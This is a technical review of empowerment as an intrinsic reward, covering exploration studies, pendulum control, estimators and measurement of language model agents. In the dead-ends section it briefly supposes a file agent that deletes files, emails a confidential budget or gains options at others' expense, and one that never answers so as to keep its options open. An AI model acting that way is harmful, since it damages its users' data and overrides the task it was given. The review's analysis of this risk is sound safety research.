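*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a mathematical example of this drawback. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and skipping the inspection to keep the display on. The display shows a digit that the agent controls and a colour that changes at random. If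 the agent picks the two digits equally often, the display has 2 bits of variety. Once the action is known, 1 bit remains because the colour is still random, so the agent's empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

The agent already knows the rules of the display, so it learns nothing by playing with it. Yet an agent that maximises average empowerment always keeps the display on, as does one that maximises prediction error. Over 64 steps or more, an agent that maximises a count-based novelty bonus also always keeps it on.

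Viteri and colleagues call this poor exploration because the inspecting agent knows how the display behaves, so it can simulate what it would have seen there. The agent that skipped the inspection can't work out what it would have found, because an alarm that has been silent so far may still ring later.

Some rewards for information gain also lead to poor choices in the paper. But Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted total information gain is always higher for a policy that explores better in their sense, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some initial probability. Their results concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, but an agent may also collect useful evidence during training.

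Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, are more optimistic about empowerment as a route to knowledge. They argue that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, and that gaining empowerment makes the model more accurate. This is convincing when an infant discovers that a stick can move a distant toy, but "necessarily" seems too strong. One of their own examples is that the moon causes the tides, and learning that gives nobody any influence over the tides.

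### A test in three grid worlds

Researchers already disagreed about whether empowerment would make an agent explore when *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, had suggested that empowerment wouldn't motivate an agent to improve its model of the world. Salge and colleagues had speculated that it might, since control requires a good model.

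Massari and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict the agent's next observation. One network received only the current observation, while the other also received the action. The agent's intrinsic reward was the first network's loss minus the second's, a rough version of $H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$. Relating this reward to empowerment requires several assumptions, so they called the agent "empowerment-inspired". They compared this agent with a curious agent, rewarded for observations that another network compressed poorly, and with a baseline that had no intrinsic reward.

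The table gives the average number of frames, over ten runs, that each agent needed before it solved the task consistently. A run that never succeeded counts as 10 million frames.

| World | Baseline | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Locked door and key | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Corridor with a hidden key | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

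In the three rooms, the empowerment-inspired agent needed a tenth as many frames as the baseline but twice as many as the curious agent. With the locked door, no difference was statistically significant over all ten runs. In the corridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest, and its lead over the baseline had a p-value of 0.041 in a one-sided test. Massari and colleagues chose the direction of that test after looking at the training plots. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

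The results from the three rooms are reasonable evidence that this kind of reward can help when task rewards are sparse. They give little reason to prefer it to curiosity, and Massari and colleagues called them preliminary.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Human exploration offers another kind of evidence. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Players can, for example, collect wood, make a pickaxe from it and then mine coal. The participants had no assigned goal and saw no score. They played for up to 20 minutes, and adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300.

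Lidayan and colleagues also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. The rewards were for state coverage, information gain and reaching the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe. Adults scored higher than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures of exploration, which covered milestones and the share of the map visited. The agents trained for information gain did about as well as the children but saw less of the map.

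The researchers then calculated state entropy, information gain and empowerment from the recorded games. Adults who reached more milestones had higher values of all three. Among children, only entropy and empowerment were significantly linked to the number of milestones reached. (In a 2025 preprint of the study, information gain was not significantly linked to exploration scores among adults either, so the adult result for information gain may be fragile.) Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best if rewarded for entropy early in exploration and for empowerment later.

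These correlations are weaker evidence for empowerment than they may seem. The study estimated empowerment from the transitions each player had experienced, treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, and summed the values over all states. A player who visited more states and tried more actions would therefore tend to get a higher total, whatever their motivation. The milestones are also changes that players bring about themselves, so they should correlate with a measure of control.

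Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an agent on empowerment, because calculating it at that scale would have taken too much computation. They did train agents for state coverage, and these ended up with lower state entropy than the other trained agents. A likely reason is that their reward used the detailed input from the game, whereas the researchers measured entropy over simplified states, such as what the player was carrying and facing. An agent can find plenty of variety in details that don't matter, and an empowerment reward computed from the same input could have a similar problem.

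### Valuing varied action itself

The *maximum occupancy principle* is a rival to empowerment that makes variety the goal. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the weights on varied actions and on unpredictable results. The formula adds the unpredictability that empowerment subtracts. With both weights at 1, the noisy screen is worth 6 bits per step and the switches are worth 3. With $\beta=0$, only varied actions count, and the two rooms are worth the same.

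Under this principle, food is valuable because an agent that starves can't do anything else. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a world of four rooms with food in one corner of each. Their agent visited all the rooms and headed almost straight for food when its energy was low, while an agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time. When the researchers made one room noisy, agents with a larger $\beta$ were more attracted to it, but an agent with a positive $\beta$ could avoid it, depending on the discount factor.

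One criticism of empowerment is that it tends to collapse into deterministic behaviour. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) reports a similar result in a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, where the agent could check for food only by going there. Maximum occupancy agents often moved between the two sources, while empowerment agents tended to stay near one of them. The criticism seems to apply less to effective empowerment with skills, because the agent must behave differently for different codes.

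Varied behaviour doesn't guarantee discovery either. In a five-state world where one action reveals an unknown fact, Viteri and colleagues showed that the best maximum occupancy policy learns that fact only a third of the time. They assumed equal weights and a policy that depends only on the current state.

The principle would also need changes before it could guide a language model. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the preference for states with many available actions disappears if the entropy term is replaced by a KL penalty towards a default policy, like the one commonly used in language model training. The agents in their experiments avoid death because a dead agent has only one action left. But a language model can still write any command after deleting every file on the disk, so with $\beta=0$ the principle gives it no reason to avoid deleting them. Potential empowerment would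 fall, because most of those commands would then return the same error.

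## What "stable" and "controlled" mean

"Stable" can describe an agent that avoids deleting its files, but researchers who call empowerment stabilising often mean something else. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2020) uses "stabilization" for keeping a pendulum upright and "stable in training" for empowerment estimates that vary little between runs. Neither property shows whether a policy will keep improving during training without collapsing, so each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

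| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent holds a physical system steady | The system stays near one condition, such as upright, and returns there after a push |
| The agent avoids dead ends | The agent enters harmful, irreversible states less often than a similar agent without the empowerment reward |
| Training is steady | Over many runs, reward, policy entropy and gradients swing or collapse less often with the empowerment reward than without it |

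"Controlled" is ambiguous too, because an agent with a lot of control over a computer isn't necessarily under the control of the computer's owner.

### Balancing a pendulum

The standard example of physical stability is a pendulum on a rigid rod, with a motor at the pivot. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, simulated one with a 1 kg weight on a 1 m rod. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $a$ is the motor's torque, then

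$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta+\frac{a}{ml^2}.$$

Their motor could exert at most 1 newton-metre, while gravity exerts 9.8 when the rod is horizontal. The motor is therefore too weak to lift the weight directly and has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top.

A pendulum balanced at the top falls over if anything disturbs it, and this sensitivity makes the position empowering. Suppose the motor gives a brief push that changes the pendulum's speed by 0.1 radians per second. Half a second later, a pendulum that started upright is 4.2 degrees away from where it would have been without the push, compared with only 1.8 degrees for one that started at the bottom, because gravity pulls it back. With random pushes of about this size and a sensor error of about 1 degree, the pushes transmit 2.1 bits from the top and 1.1 bits from the bottom.

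To calculate empowerment for longer sequences of actions, researchers approximate the dynamics near a state $s$ as a linear channel with Gaussian noise:

$$S'\approx b(s)+G(s)A+\eta .$$

Here $b(s)$ is where the system would end up without any action, and the matrix $G(s)$ describes how strongly each action in the sequence $A$ shifts that outcome. The noise $\eta$ has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the total variance of the actions, called their power, must not exceed a limit $P$. If either the noise or the limit were removed, capacity could be infinite.

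A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits $G(s)$ into independent directions, each of which multiplies the action signal by a gain $\sigma_i$. The capacity is then

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i p_i\le P}\;\frac12\sum_i\log_2\!\big(1+\sigma_i^2\,p_i\big),\qquad p_i=\max\!\Big(\nu-\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\,0\Big).$$

(Zhao and colleagues print $\sigma_i$ without the square, but a gain of $\sigma$ multiplies a signal's variance by $\sigma^2$.) $\nu$ is the value that makes the powers $p_i$ add up to $P$. Engineers call this *water-filling* because it resembles pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor is lowest for the most responsive direction, so that direction fills first. The other directions receive power only once the water level $\nu$ rises above their part of the floor.

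The amount of power can change which state has the higher empowerment. Suppose one state has gains of 3 and 1, and another has gains of 2 and 2.

| Available power | Gains 3 and 1 | Gains 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 4 | 2.94 bits | 3.17 bits |

With little power, one very responsive direction gives more empowerment than two moderately responsive ones. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in the pendulum. With a strong motor, empowerment also became high near the lower resting position, and the pendulum could stay there. Other settings made it swing indefinitely. So an agent seeking empowerment learns to balance the pendulum only if its motor is fairly weak and the time step is suitable.

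Tiomkin and colleagues connected this behaviour to *Lyapunov exponents*, which measure how fast small disturbances grow. When their pendulum is nearly upright, a disturbance grows about 23-fold per second. They showed that one version of empowerment reduces to a Lyapunov exponent that counts only disturbances the agent can cause. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore seeks states where the system would be unstable if left alone, and keeps it there by making corrections.

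Their agent knew the equations of motion and looked half a second ahead. At each moment it chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. The pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, and very small torques then kept it there. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. Tiomkin and colleagues also asked whether seeking sensitive states might destabilise some systems. They expected the limit on power to prevent this, but left a formal analysis for later.

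### Learning to balance without the equations

Zhao and colleagues' method, Latent-GCE, had already removed the need to know the equations of motion. It trains neural networks to compress observations and action sequences into short lists of numbers. Another network produces a matrix $G$ for each state, and training adjusts the networks so that $G$ times the compressed actions predicts the compressed outcome. Water-filling then gives an estimate of empowerment, which serves as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

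Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with two earlier estimators, Mohamed and Rezende's from 2015 and the one in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017). All three learned to keep a ball near the centre of a box, where it can move freely in every direction. Only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. However, the 2017 paper reported that its policy reliably swung a pendulum up, so the difference may partly reflect how Zhao and colleagues set up the older method.

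In the pendulum experiment, the empowerment estimate settled after about 200,000 steps and the policy after about a million. Latent-GCE also learned to balance a pendulum from images, and it kept a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, standing for 200 steps.

These results have not carried over to all larger problems. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Latent-GCE on a four-legged robot in a closed arena, and the robot barely moved. With their own method, it learned to walk to the centre and stay there.

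Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, returned to pendulums with a planner that simulates many action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. They measured the share of time a pendulum spent within 0.1 radians of upright, after allowing time for the swing up. With one planning algorithm, the cross-entropy method, empowerment alone kept a single pendulum there 59% of the time and a double pendulum 3% of the time. Adding a reward for being upright raised these figures to 100% and 46%. The upright reward alone failed on both pendulums.

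Chung and colleagues also dropped a Hopper on the ground. It got up without any reward for doing so, but settled into a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight. An empowerment reward can therefore hold a machine steady in a posture that its designer may not have wanted. The results depended heavily on the planner's horizon, and a longer horizon didn't always help.

### Allowing for feedback

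The linear calculation is open-loop, so it leaves out the agent's ability to correct itself along the way. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, proposed a closed-loop version. If the agent acts at steps 0 to $T$, its *process empowerment* is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{proc}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\;I\big(S_{T+1};\,S_{1:T},A_{0:T}\mid s_0\big).$$

The maximum is over policies $\pi$ that can respond to everything observed so far, and $S_{1:T}$ is the observations up to step $T$. In a deterministic world, feedback adds nothing, so the result equals open-loop empowerment.

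In one test world, a three-step bridge connects a narrow strip of land to a large open area. The water on both sides of the bridge kills the agent, and wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge because a fixed sequence of steps can't correct for the wind. An agent that always moves to a cell with higher open-loop empowerment therefore never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, so an agent that follows it does cross.

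In another test, preset actions pushed the agent down a hallway, and a third of the starting positions led into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Replacing some of the preset actions with empowerment-seeking ones got the agent around it. Once 20% of moves were random, the open-loop version stopped working, while process empowerment still succeeded.

The formula has the drawback of also counting what the agent merely observes. Suppose someone flips a coin at the first step and leaves it on the table, and the agent can only watch. The first observation then predicts the last one perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent has no influence. Empowerment defined through skills would be 0 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of noise. They suggest a version that leaves out the intermediate observations, but they don't yet have a comparable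 algorithm for calculating it.

### Avoiding dead ends

A dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. This gives an agent that seeks potential empowerment a reason to stay alive without an explicit penalty for dying. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues observed this in Crafter, where their agents learned to dodge and kill zombies. Agents rewarded only for surviving also learned to survive, but unlike the empowerment-seeking agents, they didn't learn to make tools.

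Even here, the designers had to choose what counted as control. They calculated empowerment only over the items the agent carried, leaving out its health and hunger. If they had included health, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that lowered its health.

Belikov points out that the effects of an agent's actions become less predictable when it is low on energy, so its empowerment falls before the energy runs out. This gives the agent a reason to recharge.

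Irreversible mistakes can also lower empowerment. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked cells but can't pull them. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists a box in a corner as a common trap, since the player can't get it out. One example is a 5-by-5 room with one box, where the agent has a long enough horizon to reach every possible arrangement of itself and the box.

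| Position of the box | Reachable arrangements | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 600 | 9.23 bits |
| Against a wall but not in a corner | 120 | 6.91 bits |
| In a corner | 24 | 4.58 bits |

Here, empowerment falls sharply when the box gets stuck. But if the agent's sensors detect only its own position, its empowerment falls only from 4.64 to 4.58 bits when the box goes into the corner. With a short horizon, the empowerment of an agent across the room might not fall at all.

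You also can't tell from the fall in empowerment whether the push was a mistake. If the marked cell is in the corner, pushing the box there solves the puzzle and lowers empowerment by just as many bits. Finishing a task often means giving up options. When the file agent reports where the spreadsheet is, the rollout ends and the agent can do nothing more, so an agent whose only objective was to keep its options open would never answer.

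Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent would avoid low-empowerment states, using a ball that could reach its goal through a narrow tunnel or by a longer route through a wider one. As they increased the weight on empowerment, the agent chose the wider tunnel more often. They describe this as attention to safety, but the narrow tunnel couldn't harm the ball, since hitting a wall only stopped it. The experiment therefore shows that the agent learned to avoid confined spaces, which is useful only where they are dangerous.

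The opposite error is more serious, because an agent can do a lot of damage without losing many options. Suppose the file agent can only open one of 1,000 different files, which gives it 9.97 bits of one-step empowerment. If someone deletes one file, trying to open it returns an error message, which is also a distinct result. There are still 1,000 possible results, so empowerment doesn't change. Deleting 500 files leaves 501 possible results, but lowers empowerment by only about 1 bit, because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of possible results.

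Some harmful acts don't reduce the agent's options. If the file agent emails a confidential budget to the wrong person, the owner can't undo the mistake, but all of the agent's commands still work. The agent could even gain options at other people's expense, so its empowerment raises questions about power as well as safety.

Low empowerment is therefore a useful warning when the agent's own options closely match what people want to preserve, as with a robot that could fall into water. An agent working with other people's files could do harm without reducing its own options, so designers would need a separate protection against that harm.

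### Steady training

Balancing a pendulum and avoiding dead ends are behaviours of a policy in its environment, and neither implies that the policy will change smoothly during training. The pendulum result concerns states where a small change in an action has a large effect, whereas steady training depends on how much a small change in the policy's weights affects its behaviour.

Suppose a policy balances the pendulum by applying a torque of $-K\theta$, plus some damping. When the pendulum leans by a small angle $\theta$, gravity pulls it over with a torque of about $9.8\,\theta$. With $K=10$, the motor's torque is larger than gravity's, and the pendulum stays up. If a training update reduces $K$ by 4%, to 9.6, the motor's torque is too small and the pendulum falls. Potential empowerment at the top is the same before and after the update, because it doesn't depend on the policy.

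*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general result about such sudden changes. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest Lyapunov exponent of the system with the policy in charge, measured per step. If the rewards and dynamics are themselves smooth, the training objective is guaranteed to change at most in proportion to a change in the policy only when

$$\lambda_1<-\ln\gamma .$$

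With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, small disturbances must therefore grow by less than about 1% per step. If they grow faster, the objective can be so jagged that a single update greatly changes the total reward.

Seeking empowerment doesn't necessarily make training unstable. A policy that firmly balances the pendulum shrinks disturbances that would otherwise grow. But the policy first has to learn how to correct them, and high potential empowerment at the top doesn't guarantee that it will learn this smoothly.

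Existing measurements of stability in empowerment research don't answer this question either. Zhao and colleagues found that Latent-GCE's average estimate of empowerment varied less across ten runs than those of the older methods they tested. A consistent estimate should make a better reward, but they didn't test whether adding that reward makes training on another task less likely to collapse.

An empowerment reward can also cause instability. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the reward comes from a classifier, a network that learns to identify which skill the agent used from the change it produced. When Ji and colleagues replaced the classifier's simple structure with a more flexible one, training became much less stable and the agents behaved worse. The flexible classifier overfitted the collected data, and the policies learned to exploit small differences it had picked up.

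## Estimating empowerment from experience and text

The policies in *Scaling Empowered Agents* learned to exploit a classifier that only estimated empowerment. In all but very small environments, researchers can only estimate empowerment, and the direction of the error depends on the method.

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every outcome after every action sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know. It also requires finding the best way to choose among those sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and ten steps, there are already 9.8 million sequences. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) reports that the computation grows with the number of sequences times the square of the number of states. If the state is a black-and-white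 image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are about $10^{120}$ states. Text poses at least as large a problem, since a screen can describe the same folder in countless ways.

Empowerment is also difficult to estimate in continuous environments because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, there is no known formula for the capacity of a general continuous channel. Formulas exist only for special cases, such as the linear Gaussian channel that Latent-GCE uses.

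### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm by hand

The standard method for computing empowerment in a small environment with known probabilities is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes how to apply it.

Suppose the file agent has two commands. "Home" always opens the home folder, while "archive" opens the archive half the time and the home folder the other half. This channel is the same as the one in the earlier example where choosing the unreliable action 40% of the time transmitted the most information. The algorithm finds that 40% as follows.

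1. Start by giving both commands a probability of ½.
2. Work out how likely each result is overall. Here the home folder has a probability of ¾ and the archive ¼.
3. For each command $a$, calculate how far its own results diverge from that overall distribution:

$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')} .$$

4. Multiply the probability of each command by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Commands with more distinctive results become more likely.
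5. Return to step 2, and stop when the transmitted information hardly changes.

| Updates | Probability of "archive" | $d$(home) | $d$(archive) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

The information in the last column is the average of the two divergences. The capacity always lies between that average and the larger divergence, so after two updates it is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. In the limit, both commands are equally far from the overall distribution, and that distance is the radius that Ji, Levine and colleagues identified with potential empowerment.

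Mohamed and Rezende show that a single update is enough to reach the maximum in a deterministic world. The update makes each sequence's probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same place. In the 5-by-5 grid, this raises the value for an agent at the centre from 3.54 bits to the maximum of 3.70.

Skipping the updates and choosing all actions equally often can badly underestimate empowerment. Jung and colleagues give an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing evenly transmits only about 0.08 bits, but the agent's empowerment is 1 bit because it can choose between two outcomes. In another of their examples, most five-step sequences end in a state that the agent can't leave. Choosing evenly transmits 0.19 bits, compared with a capacity of 1 bit.

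If the probabilities are correct, the algorithm can err only by stopping early, which makes the result slightly too low. If the agent has to learn the probabilities, accuracy also depends on the learned model. Jung and colleagues fitted such a model to continuous control tasks and predicted several steps ahead by using each average prediction as the input for the next, as if it were certain. They acknowledge that this understates the noise. This should make the empowerment estimate too high, though they considered the error negligible over their three to five steps.

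The computation their version needs also grows with the square of the number of action sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes one way to reduce it, by keeping only the sequences that contribute most and building longer ones from them.

### Guessing the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende's method needs no model of the world. It starts from the split that explained the four tool calls, $H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$. To estimate the second term, they trained a network called a decoder to guess the action from the starting state and the result. If $q(a\mid s',s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$, then

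$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s',s)\big].$$

The agent only has to try actions, record the results and check how much probability the decoder gave to what it actually did.

With the four tool calls, a perfect decoder identifies the two calls that return folder listings and assigns 50/50 probabilities to the two that return the same error message, so the bound equals the true value of 1.5 bits. If the decoder assigns 90/10 after the error message, the bound drops to 1.13 bits. At 99/1 it is 0.34 bits, and a sufficiently uneven split makes it negative. The gap between the bound and the true value is the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the correct ones.

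This method therefore tends to underestimate empowerment, provided the decoder is tested on examples it was not trained on. A decoder can memorise its training examples, so testing it on them can make the estimate too high.

The inequality holds for one particular way of choosing actions. To approach potential empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende alternated between improving the decoder and giving more probability to action sequences that the decoder could identify. They also trained a network to predict the resulting value for any state, so the agent could estimate its empowerment without repeating the procedure. The prediction is a fitted approximation, so it may be too high as well as too low.

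They compared it with Blahut–Arimoto in rooms and mazes of up to 400 states, using a five-step horizon and giving their networks only images. The estimated and exact maps of empowerment matched in each of three layouts. In a two-room layout, the correlation was 1.00 but $R^2$ was 0.90, which suggests that the method ranked the locations correctly but got their empowerment values somewhat wrong. The ranking is enough for an agent that only needs to know which neighbouring state is best. In a maze with spreading lava, where counting states was no longer practical, their agent sealed off a corridor and survived.

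### Picking the true future out of a batch

A decoder for a language model agent would have to assign a probability to every command it might have written. Contrastive estimation replaces this with a multiple-choice question. Take $K$ recorded examples, each consisting of an action and what followed it. A network $f$ gives a score to every pairing of an action with one of the $K$ futures, and training raises the score of the true pairing relative to the others. The most common version is *InfoNCE*, whose estimate of the information is

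$$\hat I_K=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{e^{f(a,s_+)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(a,s_j)}}\right]\;\le\;\log_2K .$$

If the network always identifies the true future among eight candidates, the estimate is 3 bits. This is the highest estimate possible with eight candidates, even if the actions transmit 10 bits. InfoNCE therefore also underestimates the information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows that when the information is large and the batch is small, the estimate varies little but stays near its ceiling, so the error grows in step with the true value.

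Other bounds avoid the ceiling but have noisier estimates. The NWJ bound has no systematic error if its network is perfect, but *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) explains that its variance grows exponentially with the true information. The paper also reports that, more generally, any lower bound that holds with high confidence, whatever the data look like, needs exponentially many samples. InfoNCE needs a batch of about a million even to reach an estimate of 20 bits.

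### Recordings made by somebody else

The methods so far usually assume that the agent can try out actions. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate potential empowerment from a fixed set of recordings made by an unknown policy, without running the agent.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what the recorded policy was trying to do, and the skills whose effects Garg and colleagues want to measure may never have been carried out from start to finish. Their solution is to learn where each skill would lead by joining short pieces of experience. Let $M_z(g\mid s,a)$ be the probability of finding the agent in state $g$ at a random time from now on, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. Then

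$$M_z(g\mid s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,M_z(g\mid s')+\begin{cases}1-\gamma&\text{if }g=s\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last term covers the chance that the random time is now, and the sum continues from each possible next state $s'$. If one recording goes from a bedroom to a hallway and another goes from the hallway to a kitchen, we can infer that a skill could lead from the bedroom to the kitchen, even if no recording contains the whole trip.

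While learning these probabilities, Garg and colleagues adjusted 50 skills to make their futures as different as possible. A penalty kept the skills close to the recorded actions, since predictions about other actions would be guesswork. The estimate is the amount of information the choice of skill carries about the future, and it can't exceed $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. It is too low if better skills exist, but errors in the learned probabilities can make it too high or too low.

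The true empowerment in the simulated robot worlds is unknown, so the estimates could only be judged by whether they looked sensible, and they mostly did. In one maze, the estimate was highest at the junctions. In another, it fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. For a robot arm, it rose as the gripper took hold of a block, then fell while the arm carried the block, because the gripper had to stay closed.

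The penalty needed careful tuning. In one set of recordings, a four-legged robot near a ball almost always dribbled it. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, all the skills produced dribbling too, and the empowerment estimate dropped at the ball's location. Recordings that show only one way to behave can therefore make a state look less empowering than it is.

Garg and colleagues also used the finished estimate to guide exploration in tasks that gave no reward until the agent reached its goal. They based the bonus on the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's path, because an agent rewarded simply for being in empowered states might stay in them. The bonus improved their basic agent's results in five of nine combinations of task and recordings, and made little difference in the other four. They picked the best of three bonus weights for each combination, so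 these gains are probably slightly overstated.

### How EELMA measures language model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) extends contrastive estimation to text. Its method, EELMA, uses recordings of the agent it evaluates, so it measures effective empowerment, which is how much information the agent's next action carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visited. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and nearer states are more likely. The method has four steps.

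1. Take an observation from a recording, the action that followed it and a later observation from the same recording.
2. Turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers. A pretrained text encoder does most of this work, with small trainable additions. Ideally "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get nearly the same numbers.
3. Train two scores with InfoNCE to pick out the true later observation among 256 candidates. One score uses only the current observation $o$, while the other also uses the action $a$.
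4. Subtract the first score from the second and average over the data.

If training succeeds, the score with the action approximates $\log_2\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*)}$ for a later observation $o_*$, and the score without it approximates $\log_2\frac{P(o_*\mid o)}{P(o_*)}$. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels $P(o_*)$, so it does not need to be known. Suppose a folder appears in 1 of 64 later observations overall, in 1 of 4 that follow the current screen, and in 1 of 2 that follow a particular command on that screen. The scores are then 5 and 4 bits, and their difference is 1 bit because the command doubled the folder's probability.

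In practice each score can also contain an offset. If you add 3 to the scores of all 256 candidates, the same candidate still scores highest, so training doesn't remove the extra 3. More generally, *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) states that InfoNCE determines the best score only up to an arbitrary function of whatever the network conditions on. If the two offsets differ on average, the estimate is too high or too low by that difference. The estimate isn't a lower bound, because it subtracts one lower bound from another.

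Song and colleagues acknowledge this bias but write that the offsets vanish with an unlimited batch. That seems mistaken, because such offsets don't change the loss at any batch size. Subtracting the batch average, as in the InfoNCE formula above, would cancel them, but the ceiling would then apply. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes another remedy, a modified InfoNCE for measuring information.

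A subtler problem could arise when the current observation is enough to identify the later one. If the agent is on a page about a particular software project, a later page about the same project is easy to pick out from 256 candidates, whatever the agent did. Learning how the action affects the later page would then do little to reduce the training loss.

Hidden goals may also raise the estimate. In one of the test worlds, each agent's instructions told it which square to reach, but the observations given to EELMA didn't include that square. As in Myers and colleagues' proof about the robot assistant, an action can help predict the future by revealing the agent's goal. For example, a step to the right suggests that the agent will keep heading right. EELMA may therefore measure how consistently an agent pursues its goals as well as how much influence it has. That could be useful in a test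 of ability, and might explain some of the correlation with task performance.

### Tests against counting

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in settings where they could estimate empowerment directly by counting what followed each action. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, an agent moved four disks among three rods, and in a 5-by-5 grid world, it moved among boxes. Across these settings, EELMA's values for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the values from counting. Both methods estimated very low empowerment for an agent shut in by immovable boxes and higher empowerment for one that could push the boxes away.

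Counting fails when the wording varies, because it treats every new sentence as a new state. To test this, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the observations in many ways. The table gives the typical error per state, in bits, relative to the estimate from counting on the original wording.

| Method | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, original wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
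| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

By this measure EELMA handles paraphrases well, but the paper's appendix reports a much worse result for Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's average estimate for that game falls from 0.223 bits with the original wording to 0.025 with varied wording, while counting gives 0.295. An average that is off by 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, unless the two calculations weight the states differently. Song and colleagues conclude in the appendix that EELMA handles paraphrase only partially, and that the result depends on how faithfully the rewriting preserves the state.

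The estimator can itself be unstable. Training collapsed when it included the last two layers of the text encoder or the whole encoder. Training only a small add-on avoided the collapse and roughly halved the error compared with leaving the encoder unchanged.

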